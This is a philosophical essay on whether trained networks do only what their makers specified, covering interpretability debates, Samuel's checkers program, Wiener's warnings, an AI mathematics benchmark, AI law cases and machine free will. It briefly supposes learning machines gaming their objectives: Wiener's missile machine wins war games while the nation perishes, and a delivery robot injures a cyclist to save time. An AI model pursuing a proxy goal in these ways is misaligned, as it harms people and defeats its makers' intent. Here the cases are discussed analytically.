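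Lillicrap and Kording think trained networks are hard to understand because much of what they learn doesn't compress. There are 255,168 possible games of noughts and crosses, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found a short list like this for Go, and however many rules a player learns, the ones left out still matter. Much of the world is like Go. People know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, and that children and clowns often hold them, but they can't derive these facts from a general principle. Lillicrap and Kording report that networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, don't readily compress to fewer than about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and that people can't make sense of the compressed versions either.

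They say that a good language for describing trained networks would let us write an equally capable network directly, without training. The network that adds numbers on a circle comes close to this standard, since a programmer could write its algorithm by hand. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* reports that sudden improvements like that network's typically come with a fall in the model's complexity. So learning doesn't always produce an incompressible mass of detail. Whether it does seems to depend on the task, and a language model presumably has to deal with both arithmetic and balloons.

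A training recipe also leaves out a lot about how the trained network works. Networks that learn to add can end up with the clock algorithm or the pizza algorithm, and nobody could have predicted from the training objective that Claude 3.5 Haiku would add by estimating the sum and separately finding its last digit. Lillicrap and Kording also admit that we can't take in the training data as a whole, although most of the network's knowledge comes from it.

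Jamie Simon and colleagues think researchers need to study both the training process and the trained model. They want a mathematical theory of training, which they call learning mechanics. They compare this theory to physics, and mechanistic interpretability to biology. They add a third kind of study, comparable to psychology, for a model's capabilities, personality and goals, and note that the three roughly correspond to Marr's levels.

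A theory of training could help people who study mechanisms by testing their assumptions. Interpretability researchers commonly assume that features correspond to directions across neurons, and that only a few features matter for any one input. A theory could show when training should produce networks like this, and explain why a particular circuit forms. Simon and colleagues adapt the remark that nothing in biology makes sense except in the light of evolution, and suggest that the insides of a network may make most sense in the light of its training.

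Discoveries about mechanisms can also guide the theory. Researchers found circles and frequencies inside networks that do arithmetic, and theorists then tried to explain why training produces them. Much of the theorists' earlier work relied on highly simplified data, and they would have had much less to explain without such findings.

Some behaviour may have an explanation that applies to many different networks. Simon and colleagues cite an experiment on image generators, which turn random noise into pictures. Two quite different architectures produced nearly identical images when they started from the same noise. An explanation that depended on the wiring of one would be too specific to explain why the other produced almost the same images. The evidence is less clear on whether different networks represent things alike internally, because the result depends heavily on how researchers measure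 similarity.

### Starting from neurons or from behaviour

Some critics think researchers have put too much effort into the lower level. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott compare AI models to the weather and the brain in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). Meteorologists don't forecast rain by following every molecule, and few psychologists explain a decision neuron by neuron.

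They also point out that an advanced model's weights can fill terabytes, while an explanation someone can hold in mind is perhaps a paragraph long. If a paragraph were enough, they argue, nobody would have needed such a large model. A summary can describe the main pattern, but it leaves out the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

Much of their evidence concerns earlier methods that disappointed. One method highlights the parts of an image that supposedly had the most influence on a network's output. A 2020 study found that the highlights hardly changed when researchers replaced some of the network's layers with random values, so the highlights can't have shown much about what the network had learned. Google DeepMind researchers spent months finding a circuit in Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights, and the circuit worked less well when they slightly changed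 the format of the task. In 2025 the company deprioritized sparse autoencoders after they did worse than a simple method at detecting harmful requests.

Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend a top-down approach called representation engineering, in which researchers look for patterns across many neurons that correspond to something like honesty, then strengthen or weaken them. They point out that a model often behaves much as before after researchers remove whole layers, which suggests that individual components matter less than how they are organised.

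They list failures that are a good reason to distrust appealing stories about single neurons, but they also describe the field as "reductionist". Williams and colleagues reject that description because mechanisms can contain smaller mechanisms and no level is uniquely mechanistic. A pattern across thousands of neurons can therefore be part of a mechanism, and representation engineering can contribute to a mechanistic explanation if it shows what the pattern does.

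This also weakens the argument about size. Nobody can hold a complete description of a processor in mind either, but engineers understand processors by moving between levels, from an adder to its gates to their transistors. The worry about unusual cases remains, though, because an explanation at any one level may leave out the detail that causes a failure.

Research since 2025 has blurred the distinction between the two approaches. Gurnee and colleagues changed a model's answer from 8 to 6 by replacing "spider" with "ant". They worked with directions across a whole layer, much as Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend, but used them to trace steps in the model's reasoning, which is the purpose of mechanistic interpretability. Working at a higher level also has risks, since a pattern that can steer a model may be one the model doesn't normally use, like the "parasite" directions Sutter and colleagues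 found.

Behaviour can also give clues about the mechanism. This is one reason Williams and colleagues oppose treating the study of behaviour as separate and inferior. They recommend looking carefully at where a system fails. For example, if a chess player saw our simple program throw away pawns when its queen was trapped, they could guess that it looks only a fixed number of moves ahead, and a programmer could then check the code.

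### When explanations really conflict

The program moved its queen because its transistors switched in a certain way, because the other move scored −6, and because it tends to protect its queen. If it learned the queen's value, it also moved the queen because sides without a queen usually lost in its training games. These explanations can all be true, since they answer different questions about the move.

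Explanations are rivals when they predict different results from the same change. Claude's own explanation of how it adds, by carrying the 1, is a rival to the one Lindsey and colleagues gave, because the two predict that different steps would fail if someone disabled the features for last digits. "It wants to protect its queen" is a rival to "it wants to win" because they predict different moves when the chess program can give checkmate by leaving its queen under attack.

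Explanations by training can also conflict with other explanations of where a behaviour came from. Suppose one person says a chatbot apologises a lot because its training rewarded politeness, and another says it does so because the company includes an instruction to apologise in every conversation. An engineer can remove the instruction and see whether the apologies stop. If they do, the behaviour depended on the instruction, and the rewards for politeness weren't enough to produce it.

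## Does a learning machine do only what it was told?

In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that it "can do whatever we know how to order it to perform" and denied that it could originate anything. People still use her sentence to argue that a computer does only what someone tells it to. If that is true of a learning machine, it is mechanistic in the rote sense, because it only carries out behaviour that someone specified in advance.

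### The missing "only"

Turing pointed out that Lovelace's sentence doesn't contain the word "only". A machine that can do whatever we know how to order may also do other things. Lovelace probably had some limit in mind, since she added that the engine couldn't anticipate mathematical truths. But she didn't think people would know the engine's results beforehand. She wrote that the engine can solve a formula nobody has worked out yet, as long as people know which operations to order.

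One of Lovelace's examples was the motion of the moon. Astronomers had calculated about 295 numbers describing it, but they disagreed about whether fourteen of these were positive or negative, and only 101 of the rest agreed exactly. Lovelace thought the engine would remove the errors of calculation. The astronomers could give the engine every step without knowing the answers, so even these calculations wouldn't have been mechanistic in the rote sense.

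Turing also discussed stronger versions of the objection. One is that a machine can never do anything really new. He asked who could be certain that their own original work wasn't just the growth of a seed that a teacher had planted. Another is that a machine can never take us by surprise. Turing replied that machines often surprised him, usually because he had calculated carelessly what they would do. He thought this version came from the false assumption that anyone who knows a fact immediately sees all its consequences.

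Surprise is a poor test of the rote sense, though. The maker of a music box might forget which tune is on the cylinder and be surprised to hear it, despite having specified every note. Someone might also learn to predict a behaviour that nobody specified. We need to ask who, if anyone, decided on the behaviour.

The physicist Douglas Hartree, who quoted Lovelace in 1949, thought people might still be able to build a machine that could learn. Turing agreed and added that Babbage's engine might have been able to learn. The engine was a universal computer, so with enough storage and speed it could have imitated any digital machine, including one that learns.

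### Samuel's checkers program

Nine years after Turing's essay, Arthur Samuel reported in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) that a program could learn to play better than the person who wrote it. The learning took 8 or 10 hours of playing time on an IBM computer.

Samuel's program chose its moves by looking ahead, much like the simple chess program described earlier. To score a position, it measured properties of the board, multiplied each measurement by a coefficient and added up the results.

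Samuel supplied the rules of checkers, the method of looking ahead and a list of 38 properties that might matter. He also gave the program a "sense of direction", which made it prefer quick wins to slow ones and slow losses to quick ones. He didn't tell it how much each property mattered, or even whether more of a property was good or bad.

He also fixed how the program scored its advantage in pieces, so that learning couldn't change it. If he had reversed the sign of this score, the program would have played give-away checkers, in which players try to lose their pieces, and would have improved at it with practice.

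The program used 16 of the 38 properties at a time and kept the other 22 in reserve. It learned by comparing its first score for a position with a later score based on looking further ahead. Suppose mobility adds 6 to the first score and control of the centre takes away 2, for a total of 4. If the later score is 9, the first was probably too low, so mobility should have had more weight and control of the centre less.

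The program based these changes on a running figure it kept for each property, between −1 and 1, that showed how often the property had pointed in the right direction. The property with the highest figure got the largest coefficient. If that figure was between two and three times another property's, its coefficient was four times the other's. If a figure became negative, the program reversed the property's sign. After each move, the program marked the property with the lowest figure, and once a property had about eight marks, the program replaced it with one from the reserve.

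The fixed term for pieces kept this procedure aimed at winning. Samuel noted that without it, the program might have made its scores agree by measuring something useless, such as the number of squares on the board, which never changes.

In its first test series of 28 games, the program learned while playing a second version of itself. It played extremely badly in the first seven games, but by the end people described it as "a better-than-average player". The learning was erratic. At least 20 properties had the largest coefficient at some point, and two of them returned to the top with their signs reversed. Samuel then changed the method, which made the learning much steadier. Even so, after 28 games the program hadn't learned how to win a standard ending with two kings against one.

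Samuel specified how the coefficients would change, but not the coefficients themselves or each move. So his program wasn't mechanistic in the rote sense. That would have been true even without learning, because the search could still find a move he had never considered. With learning, the program could also come to judge moves by a standard he had never considered.

Samuel also tested a simpler method he called "rote learning", in which the program stored more than 53,000 positions from its games along with their scores. Despite the name, this version also fails the rote test, since nobody had chosen those positions or written down their scores.

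### What Wiener and Samuel meant by "put in"

The mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, used checkers programs like this one to argue against the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. He accepted that such a program could consider only a rigid list of factors. But he thought the program showed originality in its tactics and even in how it weighted those factors, and had escaped the "completely effective control" of its maker.

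Wiener worried mainly about speed. He allowed that people may be able to understand any machine they build eventually, but possibly too late. If a bottle factory runs a program that maximises production, for example, the owner may be bankrupt before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

He also imagined a learning machine that decides when to launch missiles. Nobody could train it on real nuclear wars, so its makers would have to use war games. If the rules for winning the game didn't match what the country wanted, the machine might win by those rules even though the nation didn't survive.

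Samuel replied in the same journal, *Science*, that September. In the extracts in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he insists that a machine has no will and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in", apart from the occasional malfunction. He says any intentions it seems to have are either the programmer's or subsidiary ones derived from them by rules the programmer specified. He also denies that a machine is a genie, probably because Wiener had compared machines to the genies and talismans in stories that grant wishes with disastrous results.

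Samuel didn't change his mind. Commenting on another of Wiener's papers in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) complained that people who followed Wiener were "flaying the computer for man's failings". In a draft of the comments, he called Wiener's fears "largely unjustified".

Samuel and Wiener used "put in" differently. Someone who types two fifty-digit numbers into a calculator has put in everything that determines their product, but probably doesn't know what the product is. If "put in" means supplying whatever determines the output, Samuel was right, because the starting state and the inputs determine everything a deterministic machine does, even if it learns. Wiener was right if it means choosing the output, or at least knowing what it will be. Samuel put in a rule for changing coefficients, and the rule produced a better player than he was.

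Samuel's claim about intentions is also partly right. His program played to win because he had fixed the term for pieces, and it would have played to lose if he had reversed it. But an intention can follow from the programmer's instructions and still be one the programmer would reject. Everything Wiener's missile machine does, for example, follows from the rules its makers gave it, yet it causes a catastrophe that none of them wanted. Samuel's account of where a machine's behaviour comes from is true in this case, and so is Wiener's warning that the makers might not foresee that behaviour or be able to stop it.

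Samuel also wrote as if the programmer were the only person who puts anything into the machine. Yet in his own experiments, opponents who played badly misled the program, and he had to change the learning procedure to limit the damage. Those opponents influenced what it learned without writing any of its instructions. Large language models depend far more on outsiders, since they learn from text by huge numbers of people, most of whom didn't know they were helping to train a machine. Everything these models produce still has a source in what went in, but it is much harder to attribute all of their apparent intentions to a programmer.

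### Proofs that nobody knew

Samuel could at least have asked a good player which moves were best, but nobody knows the answer a machine should produce for an unsolved mathematical problem.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test of this kind. The mathematician Thomas Bloom chose 68 difficult problems, all unsolved in August 2026, connected with Paul Erdős, who was famous for posing such problems. Five AI models each had one attempt at every problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. They had to write a proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument.

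GPT-6 Astra solved two of the problems, and the other four models solved none. It disproved one conjecture by finding a counterexample, which took 15 hours and cost $218, and proved another in 16 hours for $247. When Epoch AI ran more attempts with larger budgets and different settings, Astra solved three more problems. It also solved the first two again on every new attempt, so those successes probably weren't luck. It repeatedly failed to solve most of the others, and all the attempts cost over $220,000 in total.

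Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) explain in *FrontierMath Erdős* that the models had no human guidance during an attempt, but could consult an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. A separate program then checked that the model had proved the exact statement the researchers had supplied. So the researchers specified the problem and a test that any solution had to pass, but they couldn't have specified the solutions, because nobody knew them.

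This is strong evidence that a trained machine can do more than carry out behaviour someone specified in advance, but weaker evidence of originality. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that a small adjustment to existing methods, which everyone had missed, may solve a famous problem, and that experts may need time to tell a significant new idea from a repackaging of old ones.

People or machines have since solved more of the problems. As of 29 October 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed solutions to 17 of the 68. Many came from a collection of more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month.

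In principle, a machine could find such proofs without learning anything. A short program could generate every string of symbols, starting with the shortest, and check each one with Lean. It would eventually find a proof of any statement provable in Lean, and nobody would have specified that proof either. But for all but very short proofs, this would take vastly longer than the age of the universe. Learning makes the search short enough to finish in practice.

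### How the law draws the line

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, comes close to using the rote sense. It defines an AI system partly by its ability to infer from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. "Infer" here means more than running a trained network. An introductory passage in the Act says the definition shouldn't cover systems based on rules "defined solely by natural persons" to carry out operations automatically. The Act therefore covers a network that learned to recommend who should get a loan, but not an ordinary payroll program.

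The Act also covers some machines that don't learn from data. The same passage includes systems that draw conclusions from knowledge that people have encoded. The definition says that a system "may" adapt after its release, so a model with frozen weights can still count.

British patent law excludes a "program for a computer" if the invention is only a program "as such", and the courts have had to decide whether this exclusion covers a system that uses a trained network. Emotional Perception AI applied for a patent on such a system, which recommends music. In 2023 the High Court decided that the exclusion didn't apply, partly because the trained network worked by what it had learned rather than by instructions from a person. The Court of Appeal disagreed in 2024, and the company appealed again.

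The UK Supreme Court gave the final decision on 11 February 2026 in *Emotional Perception AI Limited v Comptroller General* (2026). The court agreed with the Court of Appeal that a neural network is a computer program under patent law (Cascarini, *UK Supreme Court broadens the circumstances in which computer programs*, 2026). According to IPPT's summary of the case, *UK Supreme Court, 11 February 2026* (2026), the court understood a program as a set of instructions that a computer of any kind can follow to manipulate data in a desired way. On this reading, a network's weights can be part of a program even though training determined their values.

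The company still benefited from the ruling. Morgan Lewis' *UK Supreme Court Resets Approach to Patentability of Computer-Implemented Inventions* (2026) reports that the judges unanimously abandoned the old test for computer inventions. JUVE Patent's *Emotional Perception and 8 New Square reopen AI case at Supreme Court* reports that an invention involving technical means, even just ordinary hardware, is no longer excluded as a program "as such". An application still has to meet the other requirements, such as being new.

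The judges were interpreting a patent statute, so their ruling doesn't settle what a mechanism is. But it does illustrate how a trained network can be a program, with instructions that a computer follows, even if no person wrote the behaviour those instructions produce.

### Who is responsible for what nobody specified?

Suppose a delivery robot keeps learning after its release. After a year, it has found that cutting across a cycle lane saves time, and it injures a cyclist. No programmer wrote the manoeuvre, and nobody saw it in testing before the release.

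In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that go on learning create a "responsibility gap". We normally think it fair to hold people responsible for something only if they had some control over it and could have known what would happen. Neither the makers nor the users of such a machine can predict everything it will do. The machine isn't a suitable target for blame, so there may be nobody we can fairly hold responsible. Matthias thought society would have to either give up these machines, which he considered unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility couldn't close.

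His argument develops Wiener's point about control. But the robot's makers controlled much more than the manoeuvre. They let the robot keep learning, and they chose what to reward, where it could go and how often someone would check on it. If they rewarded speed and gave no weight to cyclists, they might have foreseen that the robot would learn something dangerous, even if they couldn't have said what. Similarly, we hold owners responsible if they let an aggressive dog run loose and it bites someone, even though they couldn't have said whom it would bite.

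Several philosophers have criticised Matthias's conclusion. Deborah Johnson argued in 2015 that no technology makes a responsibility gap inevitable, because people decide who must answer for a machine and can do so before releasing it. Daniel Tigard argued in 2021 that responsibility takes several forms, so even if nobody deserves blame for an accident, we can still ask someone to explain it, apologise, pay for it or prevent a repeat. Peter Königs accepted in 2022 that there might be gaps but questioned whether they would be a serious moral problem.

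These replies work well for compensation, since a law can require a company to pay for injuries even if it did nothing wrong. They work less well against Matthias's claim about blame. If the makers took every reasonable precaution and the robot still learned something no careful person would have expected, perhaps nobody deserves blame. But that can also happen with machines that don't learn. If two pieces of handwritten software interact in a way no careful engineer could have anticipated, the programmers may not deserve blame either.

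If an engineer fills in the table that reproduces the one-weight machine's answers by running the learner and copying its answers without reading them, she has specified the table's behaviour no more than the learner's maker did. If she considers and approves every answer, she has taken responsibility for the answers, wherever they came from. The table is the same in both cases, so we can't determine who is responsible for it just by checking whether the machine learns. We also have to ask what people knew, what they could have checked and what risks they chose to take.

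In *Enchanted Determinism*, Campolo and Crawford warn that the way people talk about learning machines can hide these questions. They noticed that experts and commentators often say both that deep learning is astonishingly accurate and that nobody can fully explain how it works, which makes it sound like a precise form of magic. The title refers to the sociologist Max Weber's idea that science and calculation had "disenchanted" the world by removing mystery from it. People describe deep learning as if it were enchanted, even though it is a product of calculation.

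Campolo and Crawford argue that this language shields the makers of these systems from accountability, while the systems go on classifying people. One of their cases is research that tried to infer people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces. Nobody may know how such a network does this, but there is nothing mysterious about people's decisions to build it, choose the photographs and labels, and publish the result.

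Their argument is about how people talk, so it doesn't show that networks are easier to explain than researchers believe. A company might be unable to say why its system rejected someone's loan application, but it can still say why it used a system whose decisions it couldn't explain. Samuel had complained that people blamed computers for human failings, and talk of mysterious machines makes that mistake easier to make.

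### Could a determined machine have free will?

In 1960, Samuel also argued that anyone who thinks a machine can have a will of its own must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines. Many philosophers reject this choice. Compatibilists think a person can have free will even if physical causes determine everything the person does, and some think the same could be true of a machine.

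In 2003, the compatibilist philosopher Daniel Dennett imagined two deterministic chess programs that play each other many times, with a pseudo-random generator to vary the games. Suppose one of them loses a game that castling would have saved, and we ask whether it could have castled. If we replay the game from exactly the same state, the program will lose again. Dennett thought this was the wrong test and that we learn more by looking at slightly different games. If the program often castles in similar positions, it had the ability and failed to use it, whereas a program whose code doesn't include castling never had the ability.

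On Christian List's 2025 account, an AI system has free will if we have good reason to explain its behaviour in terms of goals that guide its actions, a choice between alternatives, and control over what it does. He doesn't require the system's algorithm to be random or its behaviour to be unpredictable.

According to List, a deterministic machine can have alternatives at one level of description and not at another. If we describe the customer-support agent by its goal and the conversation so far, it could either look up the order or ask a question. If we add the state of its random-number generator, only one of these is possible. List thinks that goals and choices belong to the first description, just as temperature belongs to a gas and not to a single molecule.

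Also in 2025, Frank Martela applied these conditions to Voyager, an agent that uses a language model to play Minecraft. Voyager sets itself tasks, plans how to do them and changes its plans when they fail. Martela argued that we can't make sense of this behaviour without treating Voyager as having goals and choosing between alternatives, and that it therefore has what he calls "functional" free will. He didn't claim that it is conscious, or that its intentions can interrupt physical causes.

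Opponents of compatibilism object with the consequence argument, which Peter van Inwagen set out in 1983. He argued that if determinism is true, our actions follow from the laws of nature and events before we were born, and since we control neither, we don't control our actions. The same reasoning applies to the customer-support agent, which chose neither its weights nor its random seed. A critic can add that List finds alternatives only because his description omits the seed, and that omitting the seed doesn't give the agent any control over it. List would reply that the critic is looking for the agent's choices at the wrong level. They disagree about what "could have done otherwise" means, and more facts about the machine won't settle that.

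Derk Pereboom argues against compatibilism by imagining that neuroscientists secretly arrange a man's brain so that he reasons selfishly and decides to commit a murder. The man acts on his own goals and considers the alternatives, so he may meet the compatibilist's conditions for responsibility, but many people feel that he isn't responsible. Pereboom argues that we are no more responsible under ordinary determinism, because our decisions also result from causes we didn't choose. Some compatibilists reply that a person's history matters, and that deliberate manipulation is different from growing up. That reply applies less well to a trained machine, because its makers adjusted it until it behaved as they wanted.

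Others think the functional conditions are too easy to meet. The simple chess program has a choice of legal moves, and we can usefully explain its play by saying that it wants to win, but few people would conclude that it has free will. Martela could answer that we don't need to mention goals here, because a programmer can explain every move from a short algorithm. But then a machine's freedom seems to depend partly on how well we understand it, and Voyager might lose its free will if interpretability researchers made enough progress. List and Martela could accept this, since they use free will as part of an explanation, but it is much harder to accept for anyone who thinks free will determines whether a machine deserves blame.

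Functional free will also wouldn't excuse Voyager's makers. An employer may still be responsible for giving an employee dangerous work without training or supervision, even though the employee has free will.

Neither side's test for free will depends on whether a machine learned its abilities. The one-weight machine learns, and nobody thinks it has free will. If an engineer typed in all of Voyager's weights by hand and copied the rest of its software, the copy would have the same goals, alternatives and control as the original, so it would meet List's conditions equally well. For van Inwagen, learning in a deterministic machine is one more process that the past and the laws of nature determine. Learning may still be the only practical way to build a machine as capable as Voyager.
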